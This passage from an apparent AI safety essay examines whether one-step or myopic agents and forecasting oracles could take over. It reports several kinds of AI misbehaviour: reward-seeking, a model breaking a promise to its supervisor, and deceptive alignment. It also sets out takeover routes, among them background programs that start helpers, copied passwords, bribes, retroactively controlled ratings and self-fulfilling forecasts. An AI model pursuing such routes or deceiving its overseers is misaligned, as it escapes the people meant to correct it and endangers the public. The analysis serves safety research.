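The comparison below is a reconstruction that applies these points to three kinds of interface.

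| Interface | Most that one output can carry | What ends the step | What could carry out the rest of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no signal every second | 1 bit | The clock | Equipment that already responds to the signal |
| 1,000-token answer to a person | About 16,600 bits | The person's rating | The reader, and anyone or anything the reader passes the answer to |
| 1,000 tokens of software commands, with network access | About 16,600 bits, plus whatever the commands download | The commands' response | Any program, online service or AI agent that the commands can reach |

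A machine that accepts or rejects parts on a production line could use a yes/no signal. Engineers can trace what each of the two signals does. For a one-step takeover, one of those signals would have to trigger something that could reach the machine's reward within a second, through a connection someone had already built. If the machine controls only a flap on a conveyor belt, a takeover seems close to impossible, however intelligent the machine is.

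The strict clock also limits how much information each answer carries. If the machine could choose the millisecond at which it answered yes or no, each second it would choose among 2,000 possible outputs instead of two. Something that responded to the timing could then receive about 11 bits from each answer instead of one.

If the agent's action is a text answer, it can affect the world only through its reader. The easiest way to cheat is probably to persuade the reader to give a top rating, which would corrupt the reward without harming anyone else. To cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to get the reader to start something much bigger before entering the rating. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-play experiments in which a person playing an Oracle tried to talk a person playing its supervisor into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. But these games between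 people provide little evidence about whether a single message could make a supervisor seize a power grid.

Most of this protection disappears if the reader runs code from the answer without checking it. Two kilobytes is enough for a program that downloads a much larger one. The interface then works almost like direct software access, except for the few seconds the reader takes to copy and paste.

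An agent with software commands and network access faces the fewest obstacles. A short command can download a large program or give instructions to an existing AI agent. Many commands return a result only when the program they started has finished, so the agent can choose how long its step lasts. A time limit on commands would help, but a command can return immediately and leave another program running in the background. The agent gains nothing from starting a background program that needs an hour if the next observation arrives after a second, but the program would have time to finish if the reward for the command comes from a person who reviews the work the next morning.

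Such an interface gives the agent the time and output it would need, but the other premises still have to hold. Engineers could also let the agent issue commands but cut off its network access, or seal the agent and its operator in a room until the reward has arrived.

### The cost of small steps

The yes/no machine is the safest and least useful of the three systems. Small actions can add up to complicated work, but every step is another chance to make a mistake. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A language model that gets 99% of moves right has less than a 50% chance of getting 69 in a row right.

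Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a language model, which saw only what it needed for that move. To correct errors, their system asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes. In their simplified analysis, every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer, and each vote is independently right with probability p. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then

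$$\frac{(1-p)^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With p = 0.99 and a required lead of four votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in 96 million. The system would finish the whole puzzle without an error about 99% of the time, using roughly 4.3 million votes for about a million moves. These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. In practice, Meyerson and colleagues' system completed more than a million steps without an error, and relatively small language models were enough.

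So tiny steps needn't make long tasks impossible, at least for tasks like the Towers of Hanoi. But that puzzle has a known procedure, and the researchers decided in advance what counted as a step. They leave open how an AI could work out for itself how best to divide up a task. For many tasks, such as writing a good legal argument, people would struggle to define a million small steps that each have a recognisable right answer.

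Voting also protects against accidents much better than against deliberate attacks. If one-step agents with the same information and reward vote on an action, they may all vote for the takeover.

People find it hard to judge small actions too. Christiano imagined an AI making billions of small decisions each second while its overseer, Hugh, in principle thinks in depth about every one. No real overseer could do that. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes his more practical version, in which the system carries out 99% of actions without review. A second learning system decides whether to challenge each of the rest, and the human operator is brought in only when it does. If the first system made a billion decisions a second, the second would still have to consider ten million possible challenges every second.

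Christiano gives another reason why small actions can be hard to judge, using the example of an AI that flies a drone. It's much easier to train the AI on how well the drone flies than to make it explain why a particular motor command was right. Smaller actions leave less room for an attack, but people may also be less able to tell whether each one is good.

Armstrong and O'Rourke face the same problem when they divide an answer between Oracles. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one Oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, the two Oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message, and both would be rewarded when it worked. Many questions don't divide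 into parts that people can check separately. For example, the first 5 bits of a drug's name might mean nothing without the rest.

### Pressure towards longer steps

Developers may not accept these drawbacks. In a recent forum discussion, one researcher argued that AI systems currently receive their rewards too soon after acting for secret power-seeking to increase those rewards. Another participant expected the delay to grow, perhaps to a year or even ten, because many of the most valuable tasks depend on long memory and are hard to split into small pieces. If that is right, competition will push developers away from the short steps and small outputs that make one-step agents safest.

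A long task can consist of many short steps, however. An AI that spends a week on a software project usually takes thousands of actions and sees the result of each. If it cares about a reward at the end of the week, it plans across all those actions, so it is an episodically myopic agent, not a one-step one. To get the same project from a one-step agent, developers could reward each small action separately, or ask for the whole project as a single output and reward it after a week of testing. Developers who use MONA, a training method that rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement, also have to decide how much work counts as one step.

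Asking for the whole project at once gives the agent both a long step and a large output. The share-picking Oracle also waits a week for its reward, but it can only name a company. A software project takes far more than 9 bits, and its testers have to run the code before they can rate it.

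## Whether a series of one-step choices can add up to a long plan

A few dozen of the thousands of actions in a long project might together carry out a takeover, even if no single action could do so or start a helper that would. A far-sighted agent could spread a plan over those actions, but a one-step agent seems likely to abandon any plan at the first action that would give it a worse next observation than some other action would.

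### A game with one player per step

Lattimore and Hutter's work on changing preferences includes a way to check whether one-step choices can add up to a long plan. They treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, with its own weights on future rewards, and look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player does the best it can at its own step given how later players will respond. They prove that such an equilibrium exists even when there are infinitely many steps and the environment involves chance, but they add that it isn't always clear philosophically that an agent should play it.

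*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) calls an agent that plays a subgame perfect equilibrium "sophisticated", in contrast to a "pre-committer", which binds its later selves to a plan. A one-step agent has no reason to sacrifice anything to bind its later selves.

The game is easy to solve for one-step agents. In this reconstruction of the solution, each player takes the action with the highest immediate reward, regardless of what later players will do.

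Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.95 per step. A takeover needs three preparatory actions, such as copying a password, and each earns only 0.90 because it distracts the agent from its work. A fourth action then secures a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. Over 100 steps, honest work earns 95 and the takeover earns 99.7. But at step 1 the agent considers only that step's reward, which preparing for the takeover would lower by 0.05, so it works honestly. It faces the same choice at each later step and works honestly then too. The result would be the same if each preparatory action lowered the reward by only a millionth of a point.

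The agent would still finish a plan that somebody else had prepared. For example, if an engineer leaves the password on a shared drive, the three preparatory actions are unnecessary and the next player can take over immediately.

### Steps that pay for themselves

Some long plans require no sacrifice of immediate reward at any step. Suppose a trading system's reward at each step is the growth in the money it controls. A good trade increases that money immediately, and so does persuading another client to hand over their savings. After 10,000 steps the system might control a dangerous share of a market without ever planning beyond the next trade, because the people who chose its reward chose one that immediately rewards every increase in its power.

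This kind of growth stops when the next increase in power requires a loss. Most plans for taking over from people seem to require losses, since the agent would have to give up easy gains to keep people's trust, or wait until they were less careful. Training might find a sequence that includes a loss by accident and reinforce it, but a one-step agent would not choose such a sequence deliberately.

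The agent is indifferent to an action that makes its next observation neither better nor worse. If a plan needs 20 such actions, and at each step the agent picks at random between helping and not helping, it completes the plan about once in a million attempts. A fixed rule for breaking ties could make this much more likely, or impossible. If designers could recognise actions the task doesn't require, they could add a tiny penalty for them, which would give the agent a reason not to help.

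### Steps that reason alike

The players might also cooperate because they are copies of the same agent. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post on how short-sighted agents might still act as if they cared about the future, explores this with an example. An agent can press a button that gives it +1 now and −10 in the next episode. Each episode contains one choice, so it corresponds to one step here.

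If every agent presses, each one after the first gets −9, whereas they all get 0 if nobody presses. Every agent after the first would therefore gain 9 from a deal to refrain. But designers would want the agent to press, because refraining resembles deception. In both cases, the agent gives up reward now so that there will be more later.

An agent's reward depends on its own choice and its predecessor's:

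| | Predecessor refrained | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Press | +1 | −9 |
| Refrain | 0 | −10 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. It cannot change what its predecessor has already done, and pressing is better by 1 in both columns, so it presses. It does so even though it knows that its successor will also press and that all of the agents would be better off if none did.

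To keep the deal, the agent needs a decision theory that considers more than the effects of its own act. One example is superrationality, in which an agent assumes that others who reason as it does will reach the same conclusion. If it refrains, it can infer that its predecessor probably refrained too. The agents don't have to be very similar for this to matter. If p is the probability that the predecessor made the same choice, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10p and refraining has an expected value of −10(1 − p), so refraining is better when p is above 0.55.

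That calculation works only if the agent doesn't know what its predecessor did. One-step AIXI remembers its whole history, so it would learn nothing new about the previous step from its own choice. An agent with such a memory would keep the deal only if it chose a general policy as though it hadn't yet seen its history, which is roughly what updateless decision theory recommends. The deal could also fail at step 1, because an agent that knows it is first has no earlier restraint to reciprocate, and so no reason to refrain. If it presses, and each later agent refrains only when its predecessor did, they all press.

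A takeover is even harder to sustain this way. In the button game, every agent after the first benefits from its predecessor's restraint. In the password example, the plan leaves the first three players worse off and the later ones better off. The player at step 1 gets 0.90 if everyone follows the plan and 0.95 if nobody does, so it would refuse even if its choice determined what all the others did.

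The player might agree if it didn't know which step it was at. If it chose one policy for all 100 steps, it would expect an average reward of 0.997 from the takeover and 0.95 from honest work. An agent with a 100-step horizon would make the same comparison. But to carry out the plan, the player has to know which preparations the agent has already made, and that would tell it roughly which step it was at. It would then have to keep to the policy despite knowing that it was one of the players who do worse under it.

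A causal reasoner's choice can also depend on its uncertainty about which step it is at. In another version of the game in *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it comes after step 1,000 has a selfish reason not to press.

According to the post, causal reasoners may rewrite themselves to accept deals like the one in the button game, because agents that accept them earn more. This worry seems misplaced for a one-step agent, which has no reason to make the change because the extra reward would go to its successors.

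Training can produce cooperation between steps even in systems too simple to reason about their copies. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had learning algorithms play a prisoner's dilemma against their past selves. Cooperating lowered the current reward but helped the agent at the next step. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so only the current reward counted and the agents should always have defected. Simple learning algorithms did, but Q-learning, which estimates how much each action is worth, sometimes cooperated. So did learners under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. By the time this method compares the learners, those that cooperated earlier have already benefited, so it can favour cooperation even though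 each learner's own updates ignore the future.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none of them stayed to benefit from its own earlier cooperation. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in their simulation of a system that recommends news. Their learners were tiny by today's standards, so the results are only weak evidence of how often large models would cooperate in this way. But they show that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee that training will produce a one-step agent.

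### Rewards set afterwards

So far, no later player could change an earlier player's reward. In Christiano's approval-directed design, that is possible because Hugh can enter ratings for old actions whenever he likes. In the worst case Christiano described, Arthur predicts that a future Arthur will escape, seize control of the ratings and give high ones to whatever helped it escape. The present Arthur then helps in order to earn those ratings, which makes the prediction come true. Christiano thought that the real situation was much more complicated and that there were many possible workarounds.

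How sure Arthur must be that the escape will succeed before he helps depends on how the future controller treats the steps where he didn't help. Suppose that honest work gets a rating of 0.95 and helping with an escape gets 0 if Hugh's ratings stand. If the controller changes the ratings for helping to 1 and leaves the others alone, Arthur helps only if he is more than 95% sure that it will take control and do this. If it also changes the ratings for honest work to 0, 49% is enough. Now suppose that the escape would work 90% of the time if Arthur helped at every step. If he trusts the controller to change both kinds of rating, his best choice at each step is to help if he expects that he helps at the others, and to work honestly if he expects that he works honestly at the others. Either expectation would prove correct if he held it at every step. His experience supports expecting honest work,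 since every rating so far has come from Hugh, but it doesn't rule out the alternative.

It is less clear why the controller would give the reward. Philosophers call a similar problem Parfit's hitchhiker. A man stranded in the desert promises a driver money for a lift into town. Once he's there, he has no selfish reason to pay, so a driver who can foresee this leaves him behind. A future Arthur who cares only about his own next reward is in the hitchhiker's position. *Open Problems with Myopia* has a version with two buttons. The first gives the agent +1 and ends the game, and the second gives the agent -1 and its predecessor +10. A causal one-step agent would never press the second button.

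But a future Arthur might lose nothing by changing an old rating. He would then be indifferent, and if he paid and punished half the time, the chance of an escape followed by payment would be 45%, just below the 49% needed. The plan would therefore fail, though it would work with slightly different numbers.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is less reassuring about this. It discusses AIs that try to maximise the reinforcement each action receives. A common way of training language models credits each action with the reward at the end of the episode, so such an AI isn't necessarily a one-step agent. But its actions are selfish in the same sense, and whichever action gained control of the rewards would have no direct reason to share them with the others. Redwood Research considers a takeover by a single action nearly impossible and expects selfishness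 to make cooperation between actions harder. Standard training should, in theory, also favour causal reasoners that don't repay each other. But an action would give up so little by sharing that even slight concern for the other actions, or a habit of accepting good bargains, could be enough to make them cooperate.

The plan could also fail because of free riding. If the controller rewards every action, the AI at each step can leave the risky work to other steps. To prevent this, the controller would have to judge how much each action contributed, and it might judge badly.

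Arthur might rewrite his own code so that his successors will seize the ratings and repay him, rather than rely on their goodwill. That single action would create a helper, so the plan would not need cooperation between one-step choices.

Designers could block retroactive rewards by making every reward final when it arrives. This is already the case for an agent that strictly maximises its next observation, because nobody can change an observation it has already received. The problem arises only if a reward has not yet arrived, or if the agent has learned to care about a record that someone can edit. Similarly, Redwood Research suggests that developers could avoid keeping records of the work of AIs that monitor other AIs, so that nobody could later use those records to reward a monitor for ignoring misbehaviour.

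Neither precaution works if the agent suspects that it is in a simulation. An AI that had taken over could simulate earlier AIs and reward the ones that helped it. An AI that thought it might be in such a simulation could expect its reward at the next step. Suppose that helping lowers the reward from 0.95 to 0.94 in the real world, but in the simulation helping earns 1 and honest work earns 0. A one-step agent would help if it saw more than about a 1% chance that it was being simulated. This assumes that all the simulations reward helping. Developers who stayed in control could run their own simulations that reward honesty, so the agent would have to guess who was more likely to be running the simulation.

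### Payment from outside

A person or another AI with a long plan could reward a one-step agent for carrying out each part of it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that AIs which mainly want high reward may be easy to bribe, because what they want takes so little to provide. Even if most copies of a model cared only about their own rewards, one copy with larger ambitions could bribe the others with promises of reward, perhaps sent through hidden messages or a shared memory.

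A one-step agent cares only about the reward that comes with its next observation, so a briber's promise to reward it after a takeover would not motivate it unless the reward for its current step could be left undecided until then. If the briber can already influence the reward, no promise is needed. An employee who rates the agent's work could ask it to copy a password today and open a network port tomorrow, and give it top marks both times. The agent would do whatever earned the highest reward at each step, while the employee planned the sequence. The agent's short horizon would provide no protection, and the system's security would depend on who could set the reward.

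Developers could outbid the briber by giving such AIs most of what they want by default, as long as they appear to cooperate, as Redwood Research proposes. If the highest possible reward is 1 and an agent reliably gets 0.999 for ordinary work, a briber who offers 1, with nothing if the bribe fails, would have to succeed more than 99.9% of the time for the agent to prefer the bribe. But the difference between good and mediocre work would then be worth at most a thousandth of a point, so the agent might put in little effort. Redwood Research warns that this approach could make AIs less useful and does not expect it to work indefinitely as they become more capable. The approach also fails if a briber can set the reward to a million.

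### Tests on current models

Recent experiments show that a model's beliefs about its grader can change its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards one code style while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how much more often the models used a style when they had been taught that the grader rewards it. This design helps distinguish reward-seeking from a general tendency to use any style the documents mention.

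Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of its training, all before any safety training. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more strongly than earlier ones did, while their sensitivity to other authorities changed much less. In another test, a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

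These results make it more plausible that somebody could influence a model by changing its beliefs about what earns reward. But the documents described what graders reward now. Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether a model would act to its own disadvantage today because it expected a future controller to reward it for doing so.

A follow-up post by members of the team, *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking*, suggests that current models probably try to please graders as an end in itself. The experiments can't settle this, because a model that pleased its grader to gain influence later would have behaved the same way. The post proposes changing what models believe about the consequences of pleasing or displeasing graders. Redwood Research also lists work still to do, such as testing whether models trained to seek reward consider who will control their rewards in the future, and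 how they respond to the idea that they might be in a simulation.

### An agent that assumes it cannot influence others

Designers could try to prevent deals between steps by changing how the agent makes decisions. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT), in which the agent assumes that its actions do not influence any other agent's decisions. The other agents include people, other AIs and the agent's own later selves.

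An LCDT agent starts with a causal model, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. Before it chooses, it follows every path from its own decision to another agent's and removes the last arrow on each. It replaces the missing influence with a fixed guess about what the other agent would do anyway. In the button game, the agent would assume that its own choice has no effect on whether its successor presses the button. The cuts apply only while the agent chooses, so it can still learn accurately how people respond to it.

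The main proposed benefit is that an LCDT agent has no reason to deceive anyone. The post illustrates this with an AI that can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or already in use. Misbehaving earns it 1 point in training, where the overseer then stops it, and 4 points in use. An ordinary causal reasoner might behave well often enough to get through training. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't influence the overseer, so it sees no benefit in behaving well and misbehaves every time. Its developers then discover the problem during training.

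LCDT would also block some routes to a long plan (this application is a reconstruction). The agent would not expect a future controller or a briber to reward it for helping, because it assumes that its help can't affect their decisions. It would still take any step that was worth taking for its immediate reward, and it would still work for an automatic reward system if it didn't model that system as an agent.

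The same assumption makes the agent much less useful. The post concedes that the agent can't even ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't believe that asking would make any difference. If its reward is a person's rating, it is indifferent between all its actions. The post suggests using LCDT mainly for AIs that simulate how a person would answer a question, since these don't have to influence anyone.

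Critical commenters on the post argue that the agent would also reason badly about anything that involves other agents. One gives the example of an LCDT agent that considers burning a kite while someone is flying it. The agent has to assume that the person will go on steering as before, so its predictions contradict each other: the kite is gone, but the person is still flying it. Such contradictions would be common, because almost anything the agent does changes what somebody else can do. The same critic suggests that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it would assume that its future self will produce the same output anyway. A defender of LCDT replied that it was only supposed to prevent deception, not to make an agent safe in every way, and that the contradictions would not stop the agent from simulating people.

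Another of the critic's examples casts doubt on the protection against deception. Suppose a person is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent swaps the wires behind the buttons. The swap doesn't influence the person's decision, so LCDT allows the agent to plan it, but the person gets the opposite of what they chose. The agent would have no reason to hide the swap, which might help developers notice it.

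LCDT doesn't rule out long plans either. An LCDT agent with a long horizon that expects its later selves to keep working on a paperclip factory may lay the foundations today, as long as the result doesn't depend on influencing another agent. Its choice depends on its fixed guess about its own future behaviour, and the post doesn't settle where that guess should come from. An LCDT agent with a horizon of one step would not lay the foundations unless doing so had an immediate benefit.

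An LCDT agent might still start a helper with a single action. The agent ignores its influence only on things its model labels as agents, and the helper doesn't exist yet when the agent chooses. If the model labels the future helper as an agent, the LCDT agent assumes starting the helper won't change what the helper decides, so it has little reason to start it. If the model treats the helper as an ordinary program, LCDT doesn't prevent the takeover.

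## Systems that predict the next observation

An agent that wants a high thermometer reading has a reason to heat the room, but a system that only forecasts the reading doesn't, because its forecast can be just as accurate when the room is cold. Language models begin as forecasters, trained first to predict the next token of text that people have already written. One-step AIXI also contains a forecaster, which predicts the result of each action so that the agent can pick the best action.

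The distinction between predicting and acting no longer holds when people act on a forecast. Publishing the forecast is then an action, and people's responses partly determine how accurate the forecast is. A forecaster that picks whichever forecast it predicts will be most accurate after people respond is a one-step agent with accuracy as its reward.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper asks an AI how likely a run on a certain bank is, and the bank's customers read the answer. Forecasts of 10% and 95% would both be accurate. If the paper prints 10%, most customers stay calm, and a run follows with probability 10%. If it prints 95%, so many of them panic that a run follows with probability 95%.

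One common way to score forecasts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. Lower is better. If a forecast of q leads to a run with probability q, the expected loss in bits is

$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The expected loss is 0.469 bits for the 10% forecast and 0.286 bits for the 95% forecast, because the 95% forecast leaves the outcome closer to certain. A forecaster that accounts for its own influence therefore predicts the bank run. It chooses only by expected loss, so if the lower forecast had been 1%, and accurate, it would have chosen that one, with an expected loss of only 0.081 bits.

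Understanding the effect doesn't necessarily protect readers from it. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) describes a business owner who hears an official forecast of a recession. Even if she knows that such forecasts can be self-fulfilling, she has a reason not to build another factory, because she expects other people to believe the forecast. Levmore calls this "the stuff of bank runs" and notes that governments already respond to runs with insurance and bailouts.

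Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when it does. Their own bank-run example uses a formula for how customers respond to every possible forecast. Three forecasts are accurate under that formula: 10%, 60% and 90%.

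None of the three gives the lowest log loss. By a calculation from their formula, the forecaster does best if it prints about 97%, and a run then follows about 94% of the time. The expected loss is 0.36 bits, compared with 0.47 for the accurate forecast of 90%. The slight exaggeration makes the forecast only a little less accurate, while the extra panic makes the outcome more predictable.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability it produces. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes/no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as desired, provided there is a limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. But if several forecasts are accurate, the forecaster prefers either the highest or the lowest of them,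 so it might still forecast the run. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

### Making later data easier to predict

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about whether a machine built to predict anything would start to manipulate the world to make its predictions come true. The answer depends a lot on how the machine learns. A learning algorithm that only moves each forecast closer to what happened doesn't search for forecasts that change what happens, but it may still arrive at one.

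Suppose the newspaper in Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example repeatedly measures how often runs follow its forecast, then prints that frequency as its next forecast. The forecast drifts down to 10% if it starts below 60%, and up to 90% if it starts above 60%. (This also follows from their formula.) Oesterheld and colleagues think this kind of training could be safer, because it leads to honest forecasts without selecting among them to serve any goal. The bank's customers might still end up with the bad forecast, 90%, because the newspaper happened to start above 60%.

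In the bank example, the forecast affects the outcome it is scored on, so the influence and the reward fall within one step. A forecaster might also influence the data it will have to predict later. A one-step agent has no reason to do this, but Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that some training methods could produce forecasters that did.

In one experiment, a small learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best forecast for both was zero. Forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them raised its squared error by at least 0.25 on average at that step, but made the other number exactly zero, and so perfectly predictable, at the next step. Learners almost never did this under ordinary training, which reduces only the current error. They often did it in large populations under population-based training, which copies the most successful learners.

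Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. A small neural network predicted which type of article each user would click on, and put that type at the top. Users became more interested in whatever they saw there, and those who liked it visited more often. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user was left.

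The researchers built these feedback effects into the simulation, so it can't show how strong they are on real news sites. It did show that developers could make a forecaster change its users more without changing what they scored it on. The extra change appeared only in networks that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate forecasters couldn't exploit the opportunity.

### Removing the reward for influence

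Developers can avoid rewarding influence by training the system on existing data. If it learns from a list of past bank runs, its forecasts cannot change the list, so it can improve its score only by predicting better. Language models learn from existing text in the same way. This determines what the training rewards, but not how the trained system will behave once a newspaper prints its forecasts. Recorded data also go out of date, and newer data may include bank runs that the system's forecasts helped to cause.

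Another option is to score forecasts only when nobody reads them. Armstrong and O'Rourke, who also proposed the Oracle with a short list of permitted answers, call this design a counterfactual Oracle. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure event" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the Oracle gets a reward of zero. Its reward for an answer o is

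$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where F is the quantity it has to predict, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The Oracle gets the highest expected reward if it reports the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees its answer. If the bank would have a 20% chance of a run without any forecast, the Oracle says 20%. It gains nothing by causing a panic, because customers can panic only when its reward is zero anyway. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses the same point in a diagram of causes and effects: the actual state of the world has no influence on the Oracle's reward, so the Oracle has no incentive to control it.

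The drawback is that the answer may be wrong when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. So if a company would have made 6 and the published forecast was 6, it made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

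This kind of error is welcome in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an Oracle about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. A counterfactual Oracle can give such a warning without losing reward when people prevent the disaster.

Erasures limit training, though, because the Oracle gets feedback only on questions whose answers are hidden, which might be one in a hundred. During an erasure, people also have to go without the answer, and they can't ask a second Oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the model that the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to hide any real answers.

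The automatic scorer also has to be secure, because it reads the hidden answers. A long enough answer might contain an attack on the scorer, and that attack could start a helper. In their safety argument, Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume that the Oracle can't manipulate the scorer.

### Predicting what a person would do

Some AI systems turn their predictions directly into actions. An imitation learner predicts what a person would do in a given situation and then does it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced system of this kind would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would accept extinction. Taking over the world and letting everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, so an advanced imitator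 should be unlikely to do it.

The argument is strongest against the risk of extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe, and many people have wanted to be dictators. But an accurate imitation of a would-be dictator would presumably have about the same chance of conquering the world as a human.

Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that imitators would be dangerous. In the Simplicity of Optimality Argument, which they take from Krueger, the imitator learns to achieve people's goals as well as possible instead of as a person would. They reply that its training data would rule this out, because no person in the data has taken over the world just to make sure of finishing a task. In Gwern Branwen's Character Destiny Argument, the imitator acts out a story about a superintelligent AI. They reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that would work,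 so an AI imitating a human author couldn't either. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Rational Subroutine Argument is that an AI must be able to plan if it can simulate people who plan. They reply that an AI doesn't carry out a plan just by simulating it.

The other three have more to do with prediction itself. In Yudkowsky's Attention Director Argument, a good predictor has to decide what to think about. The part that makes these decisions would aim at accuracy, and might conclude that it could predict best after taking control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter note that making an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, but they rely more on what this part would believe about the effects of its decisions. Like the agent that had only ever seen chessboards, it can explain its whole history with a small model in which its decisions affect only the calculation that produces the prediction. A model in which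 they also affect the Earth would be longer and fit that history no better.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the second model needs extra rules, even though a system that predicts people already has to understand the Earth, including the computers on it. They say this understanding covers only the decisions the system actually makes. To compare its options, the system would also need rules for what would happen on Earth if it made each of the other decisions, and those rules make the model longer.

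Their reply is convincing for an imitator that learns from records, because the person's action is already fixed when the imitator predicts it. It doesn't apply to the newspaper's AI, whose accuracy depends on what readers do after it finishes its calculation. That AI's history also includes runs that followed its own forecasts, so a model that left out the AI's influence would probably fit that history worse.

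In the Deceptive Alignment Argument, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a planner arises inside the imitator's neural network. The planner imitates people faithfully during training so that training won't change it, and pursues its own goal later.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a planner would look beyond the next adjustment to the network. Training favours it only if it helps with the current prediction, so it has no need to believe that its world continues after that adjustment, and without that belief it would have no reason to plan for later. They also doubt that a deceptive planner could survive training. The only useful thing it would do during training is approve the output of another part of the network, which works out what a person would do. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the planner. They don't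 claim that these arguments settle the matter, because the answer depends on the design of the network and nobody knows what future designs will look like.

In Christiano's Cartesian Demon Argument, the predictor doesn't need to contain a planner. AIXI would consider many explanations for its data. One is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data and will insert a false observation when that would help them take over our world. This explanation fits the data perfectly until the false observation arrives, so the predictor can't rule it out before then.

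Cohen and Hutter think the predictor would give this idea very little weight. The beings would have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth exploiting, so it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from one of those worlds. Cohen and Hutter say that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should also believe that something like a demon has been feeding us our observations all our lives. They report that Christiano himself thinks only that the argument might be correct for the advanced AI that people will end up building.

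Even if all these replies succeed, they apply only to pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes today's leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that developers try to keep close to a purely predictive model. It shows that this doesn't reliably restrain the agent if the predictive model is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs explanations by how well they fit the evidence, so staying close to a safe predictor doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe.

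### From a bank run to a catastrophe

People can recover from local harms such as a bank run or a news site that narrows its readers' interests. A self-fulfilling forecast of nuclear war could be far worse, but log loss gives a forecaster little reason to make one. If the forecaster can accurately put the risk at 1%, its expected loss is 0.081 bits. Forecasting war would lower that loss only if the forecast made war more than 99% likely, which a newspaper forecast is very unlikely to do.

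The greater danger may come from questions whose answers are hard to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that an Oracle scored on its accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, whether or not its forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose an AI has to forecast whether share prices will rise tomorrow. If the chance is 50%, its expected loss is 1 bit. If all the stock exchanges closed overnight, prices certainly wouldn't rise, and the loss would be zero. Even a scheme with a 50% chance of closing them would lower the expected loss to 0.81 bits, if share prices were otherwise unaffected.

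But the AI would need some way to close the exchanges. If it can only print a whole-number percentage, its answer carries less than 7 bits of information and can affect the exchanges only by influencing its readers. An AI that writes long reports, or runs its own software to collect data before it answers, might be able to start a helper that closes the exchanges for it.

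## Sealing the agent off until its reward is given

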